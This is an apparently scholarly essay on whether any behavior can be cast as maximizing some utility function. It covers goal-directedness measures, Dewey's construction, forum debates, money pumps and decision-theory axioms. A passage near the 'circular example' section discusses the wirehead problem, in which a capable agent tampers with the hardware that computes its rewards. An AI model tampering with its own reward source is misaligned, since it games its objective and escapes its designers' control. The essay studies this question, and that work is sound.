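None of the conditions addresses choosing the utility function after the outcome is known. Conditions 2 and 3 compare utility functions that express the same preferences, condition 1 compares ones that are nearly alike, and the other three hold the utility function fixed. Conditions 4 and 5 guarantee that the construction works. Under the indicator of the actual outcome, expected utility is 1, which is higher than under the baseline unless that outcome was already certain. The outcome's score must therefore be positive, and no other outcome can score higher under that utility function. If we divide by the difference between the best and worst utilities, the indicator of $x$ gives $x$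 a score of $1 - p(x)$, the most that any utility function can give it. When there are many possible outcomes, this is nearly 1 for almost all of them.

Yudkowsky's own measure fails conditions 1, 4 and 5. The post's counterexample to condition 5 has three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4. Always getting the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while an even gamble between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

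A commenter doubted that condition 5 was desirable, asking why a successful armed robbery should count as less optimization for someone who wants income just because a menial job pays more. The reply was that we may want to give credit only for *useful* optimization. But usefulness depends on the utility function, and a function that values only this exact robbery makes it maximally useful.

The post ends with some doubts about the whole project. One is that the search for the right measure may need clear uses to guide it, rather than an analogy with information theory. The construction supports this doubt, because a list of conditions that began with "a rock shouldn't score as highly as a chess champion" would have had to restrict the choice of utility function from the start.

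### Predicting the choice of button

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure that scores the visitor's behavior instead of the floor. The paper builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when this helps to predict what it does. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better a utility function predicts the behavior than random guessing does.

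To turn a utility function into a prediction, they find the most random policy that achieves a given expected utility, and they do this for every level that is achievable. For a single choice among eight buttons, these policies press button $d$ with probability

$$\pi_\beta(d) = \frac{e^{\beta u(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta u(d')}}.$$

The number $\beta$ represents competence. At zero all buttons are equally likely, and as it grows the best button takes over. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the actual policy $\pi$ best:

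$$\max_\beta \; E_{d \sim \pi}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(d) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{8}\right].$$

If the visitor always presses button 5, the indicator of that button gives that press a probability of $e^\beta/(e^\beta + 7)$. This approaches one as $\beta$ grows, so the score is 0 + 3 = 3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make it 2.08, and prove that no policy can score more than the logarithm of the number of actions on a single choice. A visitor who presses button 5 half the time and otherwise picks another at random scores 0.60 bits, the same as under Garrabrant's measure in the swapped order.

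The measure does rule out one trivial answer, since a constant utility function predicts nothing and so scores zero. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. They argue that the definition is too permissive because random wandering is then as good as any other strategy, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the mouse's score is zero.

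This measure has no such protection against the indicator. It doesn't even distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it, since a policy that reliably does as badly as possible scores as highly as one that does as well as possible. Somebody who always presses button 5 gets 3 bits for wanting floor 5 and another 3 for wanting to be anywhere else. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random.

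When the utility function is unknown, their definition takes the highest score over a set of candidates. They acknowledge that if this set is unrestricted, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would tell us little. A footnote adds that any measure of goal-directedness needs some way to exclude idiosyncratic utility functions that "overfit" the behavior. They exclude them by letting the utility function depend only on chosen variables that leave out the actions, such as the states of the environment. They also mention a penalty for complexity as an alternative, which Kosoy's definition uses.

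Restricting utility to a chosen variable helps more when more actions lead to the same value of that variable. If utility can depend on the exact floor, each button still has its own outcome, so the score stays at 3 bits even though utility can't depend on the buttons themselves. If utility can depend only on whether the visitor ends up in the upper or lower half of the building, four buttons tie for best. The best prediction gives each of them probability 1/4, and the score drops to 1 bit.

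Rajcic and Søgaard make a similar point about how finely to specify a goal. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it has to be today. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. The lift example supports their premise, but their conclusion seems stronger than the argument warrants, because once the variables are fixed, two observers who know the policy will calculate the same number. MacDermott and colleagues had already conceded that the score depends on the choice of variables, and they recommend reading it as the evidence that those variables provide.

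One of their experiments contains a mild version of the construction. An agent crosses a windy grid to reach a goal beside a cliff, and the experimenters enlarge the goal from one square per side to four. They score an optimal policy for each size twice, once with the true reward function and once with the best-fitting function of the state that a small neural network could find. With the true reward, the score falls from 37.8 to 18.9 as the goal gets easier to reach. With the fitted function, it barely changes, going from 34.3 to 35.4. The agent heads for the nearest goal squares, so the fitted function rewards only those squares, which is a narrower goal than the agent's true one.

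The restriction to functions of the state still matters. The network found no utility function that made nearly random behavior look purposeful. The fitted score was 26.1 when the experimenters made the agent act at random 10 percent of the time, and 0.09 when they made it do so 90 percent of the time.

Another way to prevent overfitting is to take the goal from the agent's instructions. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an agent a task and compares its performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. Random behavior scores 0 and full use scores 1, so an agent that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it builds the best tower it can. A visitor who is asked to go to floor 5 and does so also scores 1. One who goes to floor 2 instead does worse than random and scores below 0, and choosing floor 2's indicator as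 the utility function afterwards doesn't change that score.

All these scores for behavior assume the observer knows the policy, meaning how often the visitor would press each button. When the observer has only a record of what happened, MacDermott and colleagues replace the expectation with an average over the recorded runs. The estimate, which they call unbiased, is unbiased only if $\beta$ is fixed beforehand. Suppose the visitor chooses a button by rolling an eight-sided die, so the true score is zero for every utility function. After a single ride, an observer who chose the indicator of floor 5 in advance and then fits $\beta$ to the record gets 0.54 bits on average. An observer who picks the indicator after the ride gets 3 bits every time.

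## An agent that answers a random signal: one history or a whole policy

A record of one lift ride shows which button the visitor pressed, but not what the visitor would have done if that button had been out of order. A policy specifies what the visitor does in both cases. So the claim that whatever a system did was optimal can mean either that its history was the best possible or that its policy was. Each meaning requires a different indicator utility function.

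Suppose a light comes on, red or green with equal chance, and an agent then goes left or right. Its policy is to go left on red and right on green. The four possible histories are red-left, red-right, green-left and green-right. This time the light is red and the agent goes left.

Under its own indicator, red-left is the best of the four histories. But the agent chooses only an action, after the light comes on. Half the time the light is green, and then neither action leads to red-left. The agent's policy therefore has expected utility 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, and no policy can do better.

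Of the four deterministic policies, "always go left" also gets 1/2, because both green histories are worth zero. Anything the agent does after green is equally good, including tossing a coin. A utility function copied from the record can't contain information about green lights, because the record has none.

To count bits, take as the baseline an agent that moves at random. Each history then has probability 1/4, and red-left scores 2 bits under its own indicator, the most that any ranking could give it. The score splits into two parts:

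$$-\log_2\left(\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12\right) = -\log_2 P(\text{red}) - \log_2 P(\text{left} \mid \text{red}) = 1 + 1.$$

One of the 2 bits comes from the light, which the agent had no influence over. If the light were red only once in 1,000 times, red-left would score about 11 bits, ten of them from the light.

### Dewey's construction

The obvious remedy is to build the whole policy into the utility function. Daniel Dewey did this in a 2011 draft of a paper about giving suitable goals to extremely capable AI agents. Let $A$ be the agent's policy, and let $h$ be a history with observations $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$. In slightly adapted notation, Dewey's utility function is

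$$U_A(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_k = A(o_1, \dots, o_k) \text{ for every } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A history gets a utility of one if every action in it is the action that the agent would take at that point. For the light, that means red-left and green-right. Here is the expected utility of each deterministic policy under the two indicators:

| Policy | Indicator of red-left | Dewey's indicator |
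|---|---|---|
| Left on red, right on green | 1/2 | 1 |
| Always left | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always right | 0 | 1/2 |
| Right on red, left on green | 0 | 0 |

The agent's policy is now the only optimal one, and its expected utility is 1 even though the light is still random. The same is true of any deterministic policy $A$, except that an optimal policy may differ from $A$ in situations that never arise under $A$. An agent that follows $A$ always gets a utility of 1, whatever it observes. Suppose another policy sometimes departs from $A$ in a situation that can arise under $A$, and consider the earliest such departure. The two policies agree until then, so the other policy also reaches that situation with positive probability. It then sometimes takes a different action from $A$, which brings its expected utility below 1. If the light were always red, however, behavior after green would again make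 no difference.

Red-left's score drops to 1 bit because two of the four equally likely histories are now in the target, and green-right would have scored the same. That bit comes entirely from the action. If the light were red 90 percent of the time, the score would still be 1 bit, while under the indicator of red-left alone it would be 1.15 bits.

Scoring the whole policy is fairer to the agent but hardly more informative about it. "Always go left" also scores 1 bit under Dewey's indicator for that policy, so the score doesn't distinguish an agent that responds to the light from one that ignores it. In general, with $m$ equally likely actions at each of $n$ steps, every deterministic policy scores $n \log_2 m$ bits under its own indicator.

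Yudkowsky's other suggestion was to score a plan by the share of plans with equal or greater expected utility. If the plans are all the deterministic policies, the order reverses. Two of the four policies are optimal under the indicator of red-left, so an optimal policy scores 1 bit. Only one is optimal under Dewey's, so it scores 2 bits.

The gap is much wider if the agent sees ten lights in a row. There are 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 possible sequences of lights after which it has to act, which gives $2^{2046}$ deterministic policies. Dewey's indicator depends on what the agent does after each of the 2,046 sequences, while the indicator of a single history depends on what it does after only ten of them. Even the best policy has only a one in 1,024 chance of producing that history.

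| Utility function | Result, one light | Plan, one light | Result, ten lights | Plan, ten lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator of the history | 2 bits | 1 bit | 20 bits | 10 bits |
| Dewey's indicator | 1 bit | 2 bits | 10 bits | 2,046 bits |

The history's indicator gives the result its highest possible score but leaves nearly all of the agent's behavior undetermined. Dewey's indicator determines the behavior but gives the result a lower score, so neither construction is simply stronger.

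The two indicators also require different knowledge. Anyone who saw the agent go left on red can write down the indicator of that history. Dewey's indicator also requires knowing what the agent would have done on green. The record doesn't show this, since it is equally consistent with a policy of always going left. An observer could find out by watching the agent respond to more lights, or by reading its program if there is one.

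Dewey's function gives an agent no reason to return to $A$ after a mistake. Suppose the agent means to follow $A$ through ten lights but slips on the third. The history is then worth zero whatever happens next. A function that awards a tenth of a point for each correct action still makes $A$ the unique best policy, but it also makes returning to $A$ after a slip worthwhile.

### Which version has the proof

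A reader who looks up Dewey's paper, *Learning What to Value*, may not find the construction, which appeared in a draft. Tyler (2011) posted a link to the draft and its abstract to a Usenet group on 25 April 2011, under the paper's title. The draft examined several designs based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans to maximize its rewards. It called agents that maximize a utility function of their interaction history "O-maximizers" and used the construction to prove that every agent can take this form.

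The conference version is Dewey (2011), *Learning What to Value*. Its abstract focuses on the failings of reinforcement learning and on "value learners", which gather evidence about a utility function they don't initially know. A participant in the draft's forum discussions noticed that what appeared to be a newer version no longer had the proof and used a new name, "observation-utility maximizers". Dewey had mentioned needing to cut four pages after the conference accepted the paper, which may be why the proof disappeared, though nobody in the discussion gave a reason. The draft is therefore the version to cite for the proof.

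### Policies that toss coins

Dewey's draft treats the agent as a function from histories to actions, which excludes agents that randomize. Suppose an agent goes left on red but tosses a coin on green. No utility function makes this policy *uniquely* optimal, and the proof covers every policy that randomizes.

Let $\pi$ be a policy that, in some situation, takes action $a_i$ with probability $q_i$, where at least two of these probabilities are above zero. Let $\pi_i$ be the policy that always takes $a_i$ in that situation and otherwise behaves exactly like $\pi$. Writing $EU$ for expected utility,

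$$EU(\pi) = \sum_i q_i \, EU(\pi_i).$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average, and an average can't exceed every number in it. So some $\pi_i$ has an expected utility at least as high as $\pi$'s, and $\pi$ is not the only maximizer. If $\pi$ is optimal, every $\pi_i$ with $q_i$ above zero is optimal too, since a single worse one would pull the average below the maximum.

The equation holds because a situation here means a whole sequence of observations, which can happen only once in a run. It can fail for an agent with no memory. Suppose such an agent sees two red lights in a row and gets a utility of one for going left once and right once, in either order. If it always does the same thing on red, it gets zero. If it goes left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$, so its only optimal rule is to toss a fair coin. An agent that remembers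 the first light can go left and then right, and succeed every time.

The equation can also fail if somebody reacts to the policy and not just to the actions. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can read the player's policy but can't predict the dice, playing all three at random is the only way to avoid losing on average. The utility of a move then depends on what the player would have done if the dice had landed differently. A utility function on a fixed set of histories, with fixed probabilities for what the agent observes, doesn't allow for this.

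Otherwise, a policy that randomizes can at most tie for best. A constant utility function produces a tie, and so does the less trivial function that assigns 1 to every history in which each action is one the agent *might* take. For the agent that tosses a coin on green, those histories are red-left and both green ones. The agent's expected utility is 1, but so is that of "always go left" and of "left on red, right on green". The score drops to about 0.4 bits because three of the four histories are in the target.

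Frequencies are a bigger problem. Suppose another agent goes left on 90 percent of red lights and right on the rest. For this to be optimal, left and right must be equally good after red, but then going left 10 percent of the time is also optimal. So no utility function over histories can explain why the agent goes left nine times as often as right. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness can match such frequencies, but only because it adds a parameter β for the agent's competence.

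A defender of the construction can reply that the agent observes the coin. If the policy is "on green, go left if the coin shows heads", the agent is deterministic, and Dewey's indicator makes its policy uniquely optimal once the history includes the coin. Tim Tyler, the author of the Usenet post, argued similarly in the forum discussions. He claimed only that any *computable* agent has a utility function and that uncomputable random number generators don't exist in the real world. The second claim is about physics, so it can't be proved or disproved by constructing a utility function.

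So "any behavior is optimal" is true if "optimal" means that no other behavior does better. If it means that every other behavior does worse, the claim is true for deterministic policies (ignoring what they do in situations that never arise) but false for policies that randomize.

### Painting the target around the bullet hole

The forum dispute was mainly between Tyler and another commenter, Richard Kennaway. Tyler had already proposed much the same construction as a "wrapper" for any model of an agent. At each step, the wrapper runs the model to get an action, gives that action a utility of 1 and all others 0, and then performs the action with the highest utility. Tyler concluded that humans have utility functions too, and that people should stop complaining about the idea.

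Kennaway called the result the "Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function", after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Kennaway argued that nobody, including the agent, can calculate such a function except in hindsight, so it can't help the agent choose its actions or an observer predict them.

That fairly describes the indicator of a single history, but not Dewey's function. Someone who has watched the agent go left on red learns nothing from the single-history indicator about what the agent will do on green. With Dewey's function, anyone who knows the policy $A$ can work out before the light comes on that green-left is worth 0 and green-right is worth 1, and so correctly predict that the agent will go right on green. Tyler made this point by saying that the procedure isn't circular because the wrapper starts from an existing model.

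Two people in another thread had a similar disagreement. One observed that a list of past actions fits infinitely many utility functions, which give different predictions about what the agent will do next. The other replied that the conversion starts from a complete rule for behavior, not from a list of observations. Both were right, and someone who has only the list must still find the rule some other way.

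Kennaway's better objection is that the utilities don't affect the wrapper's behavior. The wrapper computes what $A$ would do, labels that action "1", and then chooses the action with that label. It would behave exactly the same if it skipped the labeling and just did what $A$ would do. Kennaway compared this to putting a hamburger on a car, which doesn't make it a hamburger-based car. Tyler answered that a program without the labeling and choosing steps wouldn't be a utility maximizer, and the aim was to show that a utility maximizer with the same behavior exists. Tyler didn't think it mattered if that maximizer contained a simulated copy of $A$.

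The labels do have an effect, since the machine would go right on red if somebody swapped them. One can also write a general maximizer that has no built-in information about $A$ and only looks up the utility of each action. After green, it would get 0 for left and 1 for right, so it would go right. The same program would behave differently with a different utility function. This seems enough to make it a real utility maximizer, and Tyler is right about that.

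But computing those utilities requires running $A$, so every fact about which way to go still comes from $A$. Kennaway is right that the function can't explain why the agent goes left on red, any more than a theory of physics could consist of marking whatever happens "true" and everything else "false". The penalty for description length supports the same conclusion, since $U_A$ scores roughly zero after the penalty under Kosoy's definition.

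One commenter who defended the construction didn't expect it to matter much in practice, because under a prior that favors utility functions with short programs, contrived functions shouldn't dominate the ones that fit a person's behavior. Kennaway asked how anyone could know this without a theorem. The commenter called it an informal observation about the world. People mostly act for comprehensible purposes, the commenter said, and if contrived functions were the simplest ones that described people, human behavior would be random. The simplicity argument works against functions that copy a long record action by action. It works less well against Dewey's function, which is only slightly longer than the policy and so can be short whenever the policy is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a reasonable account of what somebody wants takes longer to describe than the policy, which counts against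 the commenter's view.

Kennaway also denied that the function counts as a utility function in the technical sense. In expected utility theory, Kennaway argued, the values have to cover lotteries as well as certain outcomes, and they must fill an interval, so a function that takes only the values 0 and 1 can't qualify. This seems to be a mistake, because a lottery between histories with utilities of 0 and 1 can have any expected utility in between. Under the indicator of red-left, for example, an agent that plans to go left on red has an expected utility of 1/2 before the light comes on. Kennaway added that when people hold a lottery in the real world, the construction gives whatever happens a value of 0 or 1. But that value belongs to the result, and the lottery's value before the draw can still be 1/2.

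Another exchange concerned an agent that answers every offer with "I would prefer not to". A commenter thought that no utility maximizer could behave this way, because it would have to accept an offer to change its sensory inputs and internal state to ones with a higher utility. But Dewey's function assigns zero utility to any history in which this agent accepts an offer, however pleasant its new internal state would be, so the agent would refuse. After rereading the draft, the commenter granted this point but still doubted that the construction could handle an agent whose choices go in a circle.

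### What a circular example can prove

When a skeptic asked Tyler for a case in which the wrapping is useful, Tyler answered that utility functions allow general theorems and comparisons between different kinds of agent. Tyler didn't give a worked example, and it's hard to see what comparing two functions of this kind would add to comparing the two policies.

An appendix to the draft argued that extremely intelligent reward maximizers behave badly. In the Usenet thread that Tyler started, Curt Welch agreed and described the trouble as the wirehead problem, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own rewards. Dewey remarked that it would be convenient to find some characteristic behavior of O-maximizers too, and used the construction to show why this is impossible. If any agent lacks a pattern that all O-maximizers supposedly share, that agent is a counterexample, because it maximizes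 its own $U_A$. The construction's circularity doesn't weaken this argument, because a counterexample only has to exist.

Welch thought that the distinction between the two kinds of agent would disappear in practice. Any machine that maximizes a utility function needs hardware to calculate the function's values, and one can regard that hardware as a source of rewards for the rest of the machine. A sufficiently intelligent machine would eventually realize that it could tamper with this hardware. Tyler saw some difference, because designers can build the goal into an agent that contains its own evaluator, whereas an agent with an outside evaluator has to infer the goal from its rewards. But Tyler conceded that this might not matter much for tampering.

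Dewey replied in the forum that an O-maximizer ranks possible futures by its *current* utility function, not by the values its hardware will produce later. If the agent in the light example had a third action, which rewires its hardware to output "1" forever, the history "red, rewire" would be worth zero under $U_A$, because $A$ would have gone left. An agent that maximizes $U_A$ therefore doesn't rewire itself. Welch could still answer that a real machine might maximize its hardware's output instead of $U_A$, and Dewey's proof doesn't rule that out.

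## A trader who goes round in circles: what counts as the same outcome

Circular choices are the standard example of behavior that no utility function fits. A trader picks apples over bananas, bananas over cherries and cherries over apples, and will pay a cent for each swap. At nine o'clock the trader has an apple and pays a cent to exchange it for a cherry. At ten the trader pays another cent to exchange the cherry for a banana, and at eleven a third cent to exchange the banana for an apple. The trader now has an apple again and has spent three cents.

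This is a money pump, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents as a defense of transitivity. Every swap agreed with the trader's preferences, yet the trader ends up worse off by those same preferences. The simple version only works on people who don't look ahead. A trader who knows all three offers in advance can see that taking the banana at ten will lead to taking the apple at eleven, for a total of three cents. The trader prefers having the cherry and being one cent poorer, so they stop there. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts this objection but constructs other series of offers that also work on traders with foresight.

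A utility function $u$ that matched the trader's choices would need

$$u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{banana}) > u(\text{cherry}) > u(\text{apple}),$$

which would make $u(\text{apple})$ greater than itself. (A trader who found all three fruits equally good might happen to pick them in this pattern, but wouldn't pay for it.)

### Splitting the apples

Each of the three pairs can go either way, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Three fruits have only six strict rankings, and each produces a different pattern. The other two patterns are the trader's cycle and its reverse. Someone who decides every pair by coin toss therefore has a 3/4 chance of looking consistent, but that chance falls sharply with more options. Ten fruits make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, and only one pattern in 9.7 million fits a ranking.

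Suppose the trader objects that an apple when the alternative is a banana ($A_B$) is a different outcome from an apple when the alternative is a cherry ($A_C$). The cycle then becomes $A_B \succ B \succ C \succ A_C$, where $\succ$ means "is better than", which is an ordinary ranking of four outcomes. If the trader splits all three fruits this way, there are six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice, so no two choices can conflict. The table counts the strict rankings that fit each pattern.

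| Pattern of choice, best fruit first | Three fruits | Apples split | All fruits split |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, banana, cherry | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| apple, cherry, banana | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| banana, apple, cherry | 1 | 5 | 90 |
| banana, cherry, apple | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| cherry, apple, banana | 1 | 5 | 90 |
| cherry, banana, apple | 1 | 3 | 90 |
| the trader's cycle | 0 | 1 | 90 |
| the reverse cycle | 0 | 1 | 90 |
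| Total | 6 | 24 | 720 |

Splitting the apples is enough to make both cycles fit a ranking. In the last column, they fit as many rankings as any other pattern of choices. Both also fit an indicator function that gives utility one to the three fruits the trader took and zero to the three the trader turned down.

Treating the whole morning as a single outcome has the same effect. The indicator of "cherry, then banana, then apple, three cents gone" makes that morning the best one possible, while keeping the apple and the money is worth zero. The trader then loses nothing they value. Gustafsson remarks that people who don't prefer having more money aren't irrational if they freely lose it.

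Some descriptions of this kind are reasonable. Plenty of people want coffee in the morning and wine in the evening, and will pay for both. The trader could likewise want a cherry at nine, a banana at ten and an apple at eleven. Subtracting description length doesn't rule out this explanation, because the description is short. Suppose the trader goes round 100 times, accepting 300 swaps, and the baseline makes accepting and refusing equally likely. Under a utility function that values each fruit in its turn, the trader scores 300 bits, and describing that function might take 30. The function is suspicious because it treats a banana at ten and a banana at eleven as different outcomes.

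### Which differences count

The philosopher James Dreier asks in *Rational preference* (1996) whether decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality. He thinks "maximize expected utility" is misleading advice, because people who break the axioms have no utility function to maximize and people who obey them are already maximizing one. Any real advice must therefore be in the axioms. But the axioms risk becoming trivial if we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, which Dreier calls fine individuation.

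Dreier argues that no behavior could reveal intransitive preferences, even if we ignore what else was on offer. The trader made the three choices at different times. The banana was an hour older when the trader gave it up at eleven than when the trader took it, and many other things had changed too. To conclude that the trader's preferences are cyclic, an observer must assume that none of these differences mattered to the trader, and the choices can't establish that.

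Forbidding all such distinctions would be too strict. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) recounts an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These preferences form a cycle, but nothing is wrong with them. Taking the big apple is greedy when it leaves the host the small one, but not when it leaves the host an orange.

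Dreier's remedy is to ask about preferences that nobody could act on. Would the guest rather have a big apple *as it is when the alternative is an orange* than a small apple? The guest can never face that choice, since putting the small apple on the table makes it rude to take the big one. But the guest can imagine it and will surely say yes, which fits the ranking that the split produces. If the trader instead says that an apple is an apple, the trader wasn't individuating finely, and the preferences really are intransitive. Dreier keeps transitivity as a requirement but admits that behavior alone can't show whether someone meets it.

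Mamou objects that the test is neither necessary nor sufficient. A cycle can depend on any of its three pairs, so an answer about one imaginary comparison may be irrelevant. Dreier could reply that the test should cover every comparison, but Mamou answers that this puts an implausible burden on the person choosing. The numbers support Mamou. Six split outcomes make 15 pairs, and the trader can actually face only three of them. With ten fruits there are 90 split outcomes and 4,005 pairs, all but 45 of them imaginary.

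*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) raises a more damaging objection. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and all he wants is a high return. But he hates the thought of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault, so his choices go in a circle. If we ask him about the imaginary comparisons, he may sincerely give all the answers that a transitive ranking requires and so pass Dreier's test, though his preferences still look circular.

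The philosopher John Broome, who raised the problem in 1991, wanted a standard that doesn't depend on what people say they care about. Filipović sets out two versions of it. In the first, outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In the second, people may draw any distinctions they like but must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. If he is right, he may treat staying at home instead of mountaineering as a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome.

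It is difficult to see what could make it rational to prefer the trader's morning to one in which every swap took place a second later, or the reverse. By Broome's requirement, the two mornings must therefore have the same utility, which rules out an indicator utility function that assigns 1 to the first and 0 to the second.

But somebody has to decide which differences count. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly if he had just refused to climb one. If feeling silly is enough to distinguish the outcomes, it's unclear why Herb's hatred isn't. Otherwise, it's unclear why Maurice should ignore something that plainly matters to him. Broome accepts that the standard goes beyond consistency. He uses the problem to argue against the view, associated with David Hume, that only combinations of preferences can be irrational.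 On Broome's account, a Humean who won't rule out any particular preference must allow every pattern of choice.

Mamou replies that this falls outside decision theory, because applying the theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice may say that only the destination matters, in which case his preferences are intransitive, or that cowardice matters too, in which case they are transitive, but he can't say both. Transitivity therefore still rules out some preferences once the description is settled. Settling it is the task of a separate theory of representation, which Mamou thinks philosophers have yet to develop.

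That is a fair defense of the axioms, but it does little to counter the construction. Assigning the trader an indicator utility function amounts to claiming that he cares only about one exact sequence of swaps, and given that claim, the axioms hold. Filipović similarly complains that Herb would say the alternatives matter a great deal to him. The dispute is now about whether the claim is true, and resolving it would depend entirely on Mamou's separate theory.

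Splitting the apples into different outcomes doesn't stop the pump either. At nine, the trader holds an apple with a cherry on offer, which is $A_C$, the worst outcome in the ranking. The trader pays three cents for three improvements, ending with $A_B$, the best. But as soon as the seller brings out another cherry, the trader's apple becomes $A_C$ again. Broome compares this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him, and concludes that the victim's losses are not a sign of irrationality. Filipović answers that the seller knows nothing the victim doesn't, and that a money-pump argument is supposed to offer protection from this kind of trading. Broome's comparison does raise the question of whether the trader would pay to stop the seller from offering cherries, as someone who truly ranks the outcomes this way should. If the trader has no interest in doing so, the ranking is probably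 an excuse.

### What gambles add

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function that gives each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Completeness and transitivity are the same conditions as before, applied to gambles. Continuity requires that if apples are better than bananas and bananas better than cherries, some gamble between an apple and a cherry is exactly as good as a banana. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better.

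Suppose a more orderly trader ranks apples first and cherries last, and values a banana the same as a 3/4 chance of an apple and a 1/4 chance of a cherry. If an apple is worth 1 and a cherry 0, a banana must be worth 3/4. An even chance of a banana or a cherry is then worth 0.375, so the trader must prefer a 40 percent chance of an apple and a 60 percent chance of a cherry, which is worth 0.4. The theorem constrains choices that share outcomes, and the trader can violate those constraints without ever going in a circle.

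A shopper chooses a guaranteed banana over an 80 percent chance of an apple, then chooses a 20 percent chance of an apple over a 25 percent chance of a banana. Whoever loses a gamble gets a cherry. If a cherry is worth 0, an apple 1 and a banana $b$, the first choice requires $b > 0.8$, and the second requires $0.25b < 0.2$, or $b < 0.8$. Many people choose this way when the prizes are sums of money.

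Fine individuation also lets both of the shopper's choices maximize expected utility. A cherry may be worse for someone who could have had a banana for certain. If that regretted cherry is worth −1 and a banana is worth 0.7, the 80 percent gamble is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the shopper takes the banana. In the other choice, where no banana was certain, the chance of a banana is worth 0.175 and the chance of an apple is worth 0.2, so the shopper gambles on the apple.

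The theorem constrains a single history even less. Let $h^*$ be everything that happened, and let the utility function be its indicator. At each choice, the option the trader took left $h^*$ possible, and every other option would have ruled it out. Assuming that each event in the record had some chance of happening, the option taken therefore had positive expected utility and the others had zero. So every recorded choice was strictly the best one available.

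This is true of every record, because a rejected outcome never becomes available again. Once the trader swaps the apple at nine, no morning in which the trader kept it can still happen. To show that the shopper's choices were inconsistent, an observer had to offer bananas, apples and cherries twice and treat them as the same prizes both times, which is impossible when the outcomes are whole histories.

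The axioms also cover gambles that nobody ever faces. The trader might rank $h^*$ above some other morning and yet prefer a 50 percent chance of $h^*$ to a 60 percent chance of it, with the other morning as the alternative in both cases. That violates independence, but no one can offer the trader gambles on a morning that is already over. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think of a preference as a judgment that explains choices, not as a summary of them. On that view the theorem constrains the trader's judgments, but no one could detect a violation from a record of one morning. This limitation also matters to Rohin Shah's argument about goals in AI systems.

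### Utility that depends only on states

The theorem works for any set of outcomes, so it gives no reason to prefer histories over anything coarser. People who find the construction unconvincing often reply that utility should depend on states instead.

Suppose utility can depend only on what the trader has at noon. Any two mornings that end with an apple and three fewer cents then have the same utility, even if in one of them the coins fell down a drain. This rules out the indicator of the trader's exact morning but not the indicator of its final state, which the swaps still maximize. To show that the swaps were suboptimal, we also have to assume that more money is better. Refusing every offer then has higher utility than making the swaps under every remaining utility function, because the trader ends up with the same fruit and three more cents.

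Another version adds up utility over time. Each hour with an apple is worth $r(A)$, each hour with a banana $r(B)$ and each hour with a cherry $r(C)$, while each swap costs a small amount. If the trader goes round twice in six hours, the total is

$$2r(A) + 2r(B) + 2r(C) - 6 \times \text{the cost of a swap}.$$

The order of the fruits doesn't appear in the formula, so again no function of this kind can single out the trader's history. Such a function can't even make the history optimal, because one of the three fruits is at least as good per hour as the others, and the trader would have done better to stop swapping after getting it. If swaps were free, circling could be optimal only if all three fruits were worth the same.

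This restriction prevents the trader from counting as optimal, but not the rock that lay in a field all afternoon. A utility function that assigns one per hour to the rock's place in the field and zero to everywhere else again makes the rock's behavior optimal, because the restriction rules out indicators of histories but still allows indicators of states.

The restriction also works only if states are described coarsely enough that different histories can end in the same state. If the trader keeps dated receipts, the contents of the trader's pockets at noon reveal the whole morning, so a function of the final state can still pick out that morning. The same is true of an exact physical state if the laws of physics preserve all information about the past.

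Coarse states leave out some things that people reasonably care about. In an example of Dreier's that Filipović cites, a stolen $100 is different from a $100 gift. A rule that adds up hours also can't represent a liking for variety or the wish for coffee before wine. When researchers restrict rewards for AI agents in a similar way, so that the reward at each step can't depend on what came before, a given task may have no matching reward function. DeepMind (2021) reported a procedure that determines whether one exists for any finite environment and task, and produces it if it does.

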